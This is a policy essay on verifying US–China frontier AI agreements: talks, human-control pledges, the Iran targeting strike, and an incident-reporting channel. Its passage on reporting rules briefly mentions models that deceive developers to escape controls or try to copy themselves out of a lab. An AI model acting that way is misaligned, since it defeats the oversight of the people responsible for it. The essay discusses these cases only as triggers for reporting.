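# Can US–China Agreements on Frontier AI Be Verified and Trusted?

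## The agreements so far and what it takes to trust them

The United States and China opened formal talks on the risks of artificial intelligence in 2024, let them lapse, and resumed them in 2026. The talks are mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the two countries build nearly all of these models. Hacking is one reason for the governments' interest. Singer (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that frontier models had already found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to reach the same level soon. During 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue, to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other and, by American accounts, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. The published terms give neither side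 a way to check on the other.

How much an outsider can check depends partly on how a developer releases its models. A closed model stays on the developer's own computers, and outsiders use it through the developer's service, if at all. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while several leading Chinese companies publish open weights. A foreign government can test an open-weight model on its own machines without permission, but the developer cannot recall copies once they are out. The developer of a closed model can quickly change or withdraw it, and an outsider sees only what comes through the service.

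### The record of official talks

The first formal meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, that their experts should talk. It produced no agreement or joint statement, and each government published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) described an exchange of views on managing AI risk and said the US had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry, as quoted in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summed up the Chinese account as very limited consensus with no material outcome.

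Analysts disagree about why the Geneva talks produced no results. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames both delegations because generalist diplomats and security officials ran the channel without the support of an institution with technical command of frontier models. The American list of participants complicates Singer's account a little, since it includes China's internet regulator and its industry and science ministries, though a diplomat led the Chinese delegation. The channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

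Before that change, Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, then national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

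The accounts differ much more over Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Four days after it ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did talk about AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*, he promised a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, which is much narrower than the Chinese description of developing and governing the technology together. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*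 reports that he also ranked the coming talks among the trip's three most important achievements, which makes their absence from the White House list even odder.

The two presidents probably did not sign an AI safety pact in Beijing, although some news aggregators have since reported that they did. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that the leaders discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing. The Chinese government announced only a dialogue, though it had strong reason to publicize a signed pact.

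The dialogue took shape in September, when Bessent met his Chinese counterpart on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly in New York, mainly to discuss AI. On 21 September he said that they had agreed to set up a mechanism and to meet again, and that the United States had proposed a notification system, according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that its trade negotiators had held their first talks with the Americans on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*. Asia Society explains that the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent leads, which is why trade officials held the talks.

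The written record is best for Xi's state visit to Washington, which followed from 23 to 25 September. Each government published a list of outcomes, and the lists agree on substance. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the Chinese version: a dialogue to exchange views on AI risks and benefits, a next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same three elements.

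The two governments differ on what to call the technology. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint. Two governments that have not agreed on a name for the technology have probably not agreed on which systems their promises cover. The Chinese release also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, but no plan to sign anything on AI.

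On 19 November, the leaders met in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, which is a general principle rather than one about armed forces. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" in a television interview and added that the two had not discussed what the minimum was, if the second-hand report in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) is accurate. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

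The most ambitious promise of 2026 is also the least documented. The only record of it is one American official's account of a conversation. This is a problem even before inspections begin, because two governments that never agreed on the wording of a commitment can disagree in good faith about whether one of them has broken it.

### Verification, credibility and the price of cheating

A promise between rivals can have two problems. One side might be able to break it unnoticed, which is a failure of verification. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. The other problem is a failure of credibility, which means there is little reason to expect a party to keep the promise.

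Whether a promise can be verified is a separate question from whether it can be believed. Suppose a government pledges that its companies will publish no more open-weight models above some level of ability. Anyone online would notice a breach within hours, but the pledge is worth little if the government can drop it next month without consequences. A foreign observer would have almost no way to check a pledge to keep a human in the chain of nuclear command, yet that pledge is fairly believable because it is hard to see what either leader would gain by handing the decision to a machine. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, discussing a long-running exchange between American and Chinese scholars, said that the two governments do not trust one another on these issues and that such talks rest on mutual interest. When the two sides' interests coincide closely enough, an agreement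 needs little verification.

Where they do not, some arithmetic helps. Take a government that is thinking of breaking a promise. If it cheats and gets away with it, it gains G, compared with what it would have had by complying. If the other side catches it in time, it loses L, again compared with complying. Call the probability of being caught in time p. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − p)G − pL. Compliance pays when that figure is zero or less, which comes to:

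p ≥ G / (G + L)

Let the gain and the loss both be 1. Then p has to be at least 0.5, and a monitoring system no better than a coin toss will do. Now let the gain be 9 and leave the loss at 1. The required probability jumps to 0.9. Under the coin-toss system cheating would now be worth 4 on average, and no sensible government would expect the promise to hold. There are two ways to repair it: watch far more closely, or raise the penalty to 9, at which point a coin toss is enough again. (The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured G or L for a real AI agreement.)

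Detection has to come "in time" because a cheater that has already secured its advantage keeps G whatever happens next. In the formula, a breach discovered that late is almost equivalent to one the monitors missed.

False alarms also raise the threshold. If a government that complies still has a probability q of being wrongly accused and punished, its expected loss from complying is qL, and the threshold becomes (G + qL) / (G + L). With G and L both at 1 and q at 0.2, monitors have to catch 60 per cent of real breaches instead of half. Evidence about software is often ambiguous, so q is unlikely to be zero.

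For frontier AI, G looks large, at least to the people who decide. After the Washington summit, Trump said that the United States was leading by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A leader who thinks a few months' advantage could be decisive will put a high value on a few months of undetected cheating, and these two statements suggest that both sides have such leaders.

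The penalty for cheating, L, is more awkward. The obvious American penalty is to restrict sales of advanced chips, but the United States already does this, and it tightened the rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Existing restrictions can deter cheating only if compliance would lift them. Singer argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, and he may well be right on other grounds. But ruling out that trade also gives up one of the few large penalties available, so the chance of detection, p, would have to be higher to compensate.

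### Why inspection is hard to accept

Rivals seldom agree to inspect each other thoroughly, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive for both sides, so a deal to arm less should leave both better off, yet such deals are rare in history. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to make a country's weapons programmes transparent enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so transparent that it threatens the country's own security, and that often no arrangement does both. They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. In a case like Iraq's, inspectors who search a military site for banned weapons also learn its layout, which would help anyone planning to bomb it.

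More intrusive inspection raises p, but it also does more damage to the inspected side by exposing more. A deal is possible only if some level of access raises p above the threshold in the compliance condition while keeping the damage smaller than the agreement's value. Many levels of access may meet both requirements when the threshold is 0.5, but a threshold of 0.9 requires much deeper inspection, and there may be no level that meets both.

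Superpowers have occasionally found a way around this. The 1972 SALT agreement limited Soviet and American missile launchers, and each side counted the other's silos by satellite, without on-site inspections. This worked because silos are large and don't move, and satellite photos of them reveal little about the missiles' design.

A frontier model has none of these advantages. It is a file, and the things an inspector might want to examine (the parameters, the training methods, the results of dangerous-capability tests) are nearly the same things a rival would most like to steal. Even discussions between governments could reveal sensitive information. Singer wants the two governments to compare how they test models for extreme risks, but he would forbid them to explain how they try to extract sensitive data from a model or to share specialist biological knowledge. He also wants American developers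 to help officials avoid revealing secrets by accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the incident channel lasts will also depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Trump was blunter when asked in September about cooperation with China, saying he was "not looking to open it up".

### Costly signals and domestic penalties

Even if inspection is difficult, a government may still give its rival grounds for confidence by sending a costly signal, an act it would be less likely to take if it did not mean to keep its word. A bare assurance carries little information, since a government that meant to cheat would offer the same one. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by giving up something now that it will not get back whatever it does later,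 or it can tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty if it goes back on its word.

A government's own public may punish it for breaking an agreement. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that a leader who takes a public stand and then retreats suffers for it at home, and that foreign governments, knowing this, have reason to take the stand seriously. He was writing about threats in a crisis, but the same reasoning applies to promises. He also thought that democracies could use this mechanism better, because voters can remove a leader.

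Both parts of the argument have critics. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that leaders in actual crises usually keep their threats vague enough to escape from, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) showed that the Chinese government has a version of the mechanism too. It allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, which made it harder for the government to back down. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, it held protesters back and kept its freedom to compromise.

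By this standard, the AI statements of 2026 do very little to hold leaders to their word. Snyder and Borghard's point about vagueness applies to "minimum guardrails", since no voter or newspaper could show that Trump had fallen short of a minimum he declined to define. But he clearly and publicly declared in Shenzhen that he opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. If Fearon is right about domestic audiences, Trump would lose support at home for accepting restraint, not for abandoning it.

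A government's commitment would be easier to believe if it had already put money and effort into carrying it out. Asia Society's analysts argue that neither government has yet built an institution with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Building one takes money, staff and a fight among ministries, so doing it would give the rival some evidence of commitment. That evidence would be limited, because the institution would also be useful for purely national ends.

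### A precedent: the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

Washington and Beijing have made a similar promise before, about conduct that is secret, digital and profitable. On 25 September 2015, during an earlier state visit by Xi, he and Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for its companies' commercial advantage. They also set up ministerial meetings twice a year and a hotline for complaints about how the other side handled requests for help with cybercrime, but neither side gained any right of inspection.

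The wording did not prohibit ordinary espionage, which made violations hard to prove. Investigators can often tell that an intruder copied the designs of a jet engine, but to prove a violation they would also have to know whether the designs went to an air force or a manufacturer.

Private security firms tracked the hacking, and their early findings differed. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered a longer period and studied 72 groups that the firm suspected of operating from China. It counted about 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

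This striking fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye linked it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of Chinese hacking units, and American pressure, such as the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 and the threat of sanctions in 2015. The agreement may have helped, but we can't tell from the figures by how much. FireEye also thought that the remaining hackers had become more selective, so some of the fall could reflect attacks that it missed. In the compliance condition, that would mean a lower p without any change in behaviour.

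American officials later concluded that the promise had failed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their service providers, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct broke China's commitments. The Chinese government denied the allegations. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over hacking but also over many other complaints, so ending the hacking alone would probably not have removed them. In 2015, by contrast, China could hope to avoid the threatened sanctions by changing its conduct.

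Verification was also easier in 2015 than it would be for most AI promises. The break-ins happened on the victims' own computers, so American firms could look for traces without China's permission and without revealing much about themselves. A company that trains a forbidden model in its own data centre, or an army that quietly lets software choose its targets, leaves no traces on the other side's computers.

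## Pledges of human control over nuclear and military decisions

The two governments have made two pledges to keep people in charge of weapons. The Lima pledge of 2024 is one published sentence about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers military decisions in general, but outsiders know it only from what American officials have said.

### What the leaders agreed

In the text that the White House published after Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The next sentence, about developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", is too vague for anyone to break. The nuclear sentence is clearer, but it covers only the decision to fire, not the sensors and software that leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. The leaders also affirmed a need without promising to act on it. MacCarthy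 and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Bessent described the 2026 understanding in a single television interview, and his wording shifted during it. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is "super intelligence") and that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported. If a person must be involved in any military decision, someone has to check each target that software picks. But if the rule applies only to launching a major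 operation, a president could satisfy it by ordering a war, and software could pick every target from then on.

The Chinese account has neither version, only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* shows that he had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, so they are weak evidence that he agreed to anything new in Shenzhen. They don't contradict Bessent, since control over AI in general includes control over armed AI. But if Washington accused Beijing of breaking the understanding, a Chinese official could truthfully reply that China's published account never mentioned military operations. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters only that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", and that the White House did not answer a request for details.

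On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to a written declaration that dealt partly with weapons. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published nearly identical versions. Its points cover nuclear risk, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, and none is about AI. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). The American and Chinese governments therefore left human control out of a text that covered nuclear weapons and had a very low bar for inclusion. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as Russia's part in the drafting, but it makes Bessent's account harder to rely on.

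### Why outsiders cannot see the decision

Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union brought into service a partly automated system called Perimeter. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could order the surviving missiles to fire. The American public first read about it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Perimeter would arguably have satisfied the Lima sentence because there were people in the bunker, but the sentence doesn't help settle whether their role should count as human control.

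Software makes these pledges even harder to verify. A targeting program that waits for an officer's approval can run on the same computers as one that doesn't, and the two can differ by a single setting. An engineer could change that setting in a crisis and change it back afterwards, and satellites would not detect either change. Inspecting the code would only show what was on the machines at the time of the inspection.

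Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It also leaves the words "major" and "involved" undefined. It is unclear whether sinking one patrol boat would be a "major" operation. An officer who draws a box on a map and releases drones to hunt inside it is, in some sense, "involved" in every strike that follows.

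When a person signs off on each strike, the records show a name and a time beside the authorisation, but not whether that person made the decision. The officer may have examined the evidence and compared alternatives, and might have come to a different answer, or may have had only a minute or two to object to a recommendation that arrived with the coordinates and priority already attached. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the time operators have to review target files is "exceedingly small", in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, goes further and warns that machines may shape a decision before it reaches any human, according to a summary of the same article, Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*.

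Pressure to act quickly gives commanders a reason to shift from making decisions to approving an AI system's recommendations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. This shift can happen gradually, without anyone choosing to break a pledge of human control.

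### The Iran war as a test

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, almost nine months before Bessent's interview, so nothing that day could have breached the understanding. But the campaign shows what his wording would have required of a military that uses AI heavily.

American forces planned it with the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture that commanders use for tasks from choosing targets to coordinating strikes. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was reportedly used within Maven to recommend and rank targets and supply their coordinates.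 Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which relays American newspaper investigations, adds that about 20 people could do in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks.

On the first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as military. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to that database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry.

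Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials said that the compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, software might have prevented the mistake, since even a simple internet search could have turned up the school. Officials from the internal inquiry later told the Los Angeles Times that the planners were in a hurry, and that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence, for reasons that remain unclear. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths by about 90 per cent, and nobody from those teams looked at Minab. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there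 is no evidence its software was at fault. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* relays a further claim from CNN's sources that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

These accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. People made the original error, and others later trusted a system to catch it, though it may not have been designed to do that. The inquiry officials' account deserves more weight because they had seen the evidence, but they spoke anonymously, and attributing the error to many small causes spreads the blame.

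Whichever version is right, the attack on Minab would have complied with every version of Bessent's wording, because a president ordered the operation and analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all took part in the process that led to the strike. A near-miss with China would have complied too. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, with aircraft already in the air, because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons materials. The claim was false, and someone had produced the report with a chatbot, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, which relays CNN. Officials found the mistake in time, which is a point in favour of human control. But no rule about who decides would have kept the false claim out of the report, because the error was in the information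 people used to make the decision.

Foreign observers could not have told from the strikes how much control people had over the bombing. Observers in Tehran or Beijing could count the strikes, more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, but they would have seen the same strikes whether 20 people or 2,000 had vetted the targets. If 20 people had vetted all of them during that day, without sleeping, each target would have had about 29 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, each would have had 48 hours of working time. Neither figure describes what happened, because planners prepared many targets beforehand.

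American insiders have not found it much easier to get information about the strike. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the attack, let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual full intelligence review. A US official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. Central Command received the inquiry's findings in April. O'Connor reported that by late November the Pentagon still had not released them. A Chinese verifier has no chance of seeing a file that even senators cannot get.

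### Is such a pledge worth having?

A pledge of human control may work with almost no monitoring, at least for nuclear weapons, because a leader would gain so little by breaking it. MacCarthy and Schonander think the Lima statement could be a model for later understandings, largely for this reason. A public pledge can also help officials at home. For example, a general who opposes automating part of the launch process can point out that the president has publicly committed to human control.

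The Shenzhen declaration's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a history that supports both sides of the argument. Ronald Reagan used it in 1984, and the American and Soviet governments adopted it jointly in 1985. Two years later the two governments signed a treaty that banned a class of missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory, so the unverifiable statement at least did not prevent a treaty that could be verified. But when the three leaders repeated the statement in 2026, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired nine months earlier, and they announced no talks to replace it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation positive and added, "We need much more than rhetoric", according to The Korea Times.

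The case against the 2026 understanding is stronger. Speed helps win battles, so each side gains by letting software do more and will suspect the other of doing so. Frudd reports that Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The plans are compatible with Bessent's promise, but a Chinese planner would probably give them more weight. A norm also needs wording that people can repeat, and the two governments have published none. The understanding offers no protection against accidents like the one with the Chinese ship, and the worst outcome would be for officials to believe it does.

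### What could be checked in part

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers the warning systems that the Lima sentence leaves out. Foreign officials can read the review and will notice if a later edition drops the promise, but they cannot tell whether officers follow it. A law would be harder to reverse than published doctrine. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military, but Congress has passed neither.

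Officers from the two militaries could also question each other, and the crisis-communication memorandum that the militaries agreed in September to sign would give them an occasion to do so. They could ask what counts as "major", how long a reviewer has for each target, who can switch off the approval step, and what the system does when it loses contact with headquarters. The answers might be false, but officers who lied would have to stay consistent across many meetings, and even vague answers would be informative.

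The two sides could go further with a joint exercise in which each runs a fictional campaign on invented data and plants some bad targets, such as a barracks that had become a hospital. Observers would count how many the reviewers caught. This would test whether reviewers were making decisions or just approving targets, which ordinary records don't show, and neither side would have to reveal its real software. But the exercise would only show what officers can do in calm conditions with foreign observers present, and a government could still run its wars differently.

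Published investigations of disasters give the best evidence of what officers do in a real war. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Minab report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft would also press for its release, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. China has no independent legislature or press that could force the government to release a comparable report. If the Minab report were made public, Chinese officials would learn how American commanders supervise their software without the Americans learning anything similar about China.

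## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 looks easier to check than an army's use of AI to choose targets. Each government would know whether it had received a warning, while outsiders can't see whether a person or a program chose a target. But neither government would know how many incidents the other had failed to notice or chosen not to report.

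### What the governments agreed and what they left open

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House's fact sheet each describe the agreement on the channel in one sentence. Neither government has published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, the name of the office that would answer, or any requirement that companies pass on what they know.

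Bessent has described the trigger in several ways. On 20 September he proposed a channel for incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A day later he told CNBC that the two sides still had to agree on the leading dangers, and he suggested uncontrollable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, often online) and non-state hackers, as *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports. By November he was saying that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These descriptions cover different events. If a criminal gang used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, Washington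 would probably want to hear about it, but Beijing might no longer regard the model as its own.

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. The two countries are already in dispute over model theft. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Beijing called the accusation groundless, and it would be unlikely to welcome a channel that Washington used to make more such accusations.

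The Chinese government has said even less about the channel than Bessent has. On 28 September a journalist suggested to foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun that the mechanism followed the American approach, which is limited to safety and early warning, more than China's own. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main venue for governing AI and that China was willing to keep communicating through the dialogue, according to Sputnik's Chinese service, but he did not promise any notifications.

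Officials expected to settle some of this in November, but it is unclear whether that round took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue by 11 November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), took him to mean that preparations had begun, and reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on that date by early December. The talks may have been postponed, or the delegations may have met without announcing it. Washington may also consider the round finished, because it promised only an "exchange" by November in its fact sheet, and The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. In its readout of that meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping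 Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. No published account of any of these contacts adds a trigger, a contact point or a deadline.

The two militaries' talks were easier to follow that month. The Korea Times reports that their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Even there, work on the promised memorandum has been slow because American officials disagree about it.

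### The path of a warning

Suppose a company's AI agents break into a computer system in the other country. Five things have to happen before the other government hears about it from the company's government.

1. The company has to notice. It may be running hundreds of agents at once, and the owner of the broken system may find the intrusion first, or nobody may find it for months.
2. The company has to tell its own government. Bessent wants developers to be liable for what their agents do. That gives them a reason to be careful, but where no law requires a report it also gives their lawyers a reason to advise silence.
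3. The report has to reach an official who can use the channel. Neither government has named one. In China, several agencies share authority over AI companies, and a report to one of them may not reach the others.
4. The government has to decide to send a warning. A warning can embarrass the sender, and it can also point a rival's hackers to a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.
5. The other capital has to answer the call and believe it. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

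The hardest part of the last step may be convincing the other government, because a bare assurance would not be enough. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, supports a hotline, but he says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that AI agents inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

If each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, a warning gets through about 59 per cent of the time. If each works seven times in ten, it gets through about 17 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the true rates, but warnings can often fail to get through even when each step is fairly reliable. A direct line between the capitals improves only the last step.

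### What companies have to report

Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026 that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies does not require the companies to notify regulators either. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, and other officials would have to turn its recommendations into binding rules.

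California and New York have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Congress could override both laws.

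China has shorter deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, issued national rules on cybersecurity incidents in 2025. TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, has also published an emergency guide for generative AI services, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Main triggers |
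|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Death, injury or catastrophe; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| China's 2025 incident rules | Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Serious damage to networks, systems or data |
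| China's 2025 incident rules | Most other network operators | 4 hours | The same |
| TC260's emergency guide | Providers of generative AI services | Advisory only | Mostly banned content, leaked data and attacks on the service |

The Chinese rules could get news of a serious break-in to Beijing on the same day. An ordinary operator has four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator, which has one more hour to tell the CAC if the incident is in one of the top two grades. But the grades depend on damage, such as the number of people whose data leaked or the money lost. An AI agent that knocked out a power company's network would qualify, but a model that tried and failed to copy itself out of a laboratory probably would not, because it would have done no damage. And because the rules cover systems in China, a Chinese company whose agents broke into a foreign website might have no clear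 duty to report it.

California's definition comes closer to the behaviour that worries safety researchers, because it includes a model that deceives its own developer. But other incidents generally have to involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that broke into a government database without hurting anyone could fall outside the definition.

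Reports are also of little use to a government that can't assess them. Lee and Hedlin note that CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China has no equivalent body. Many of its best technical specialists work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal records.

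### Three incidents from 2026

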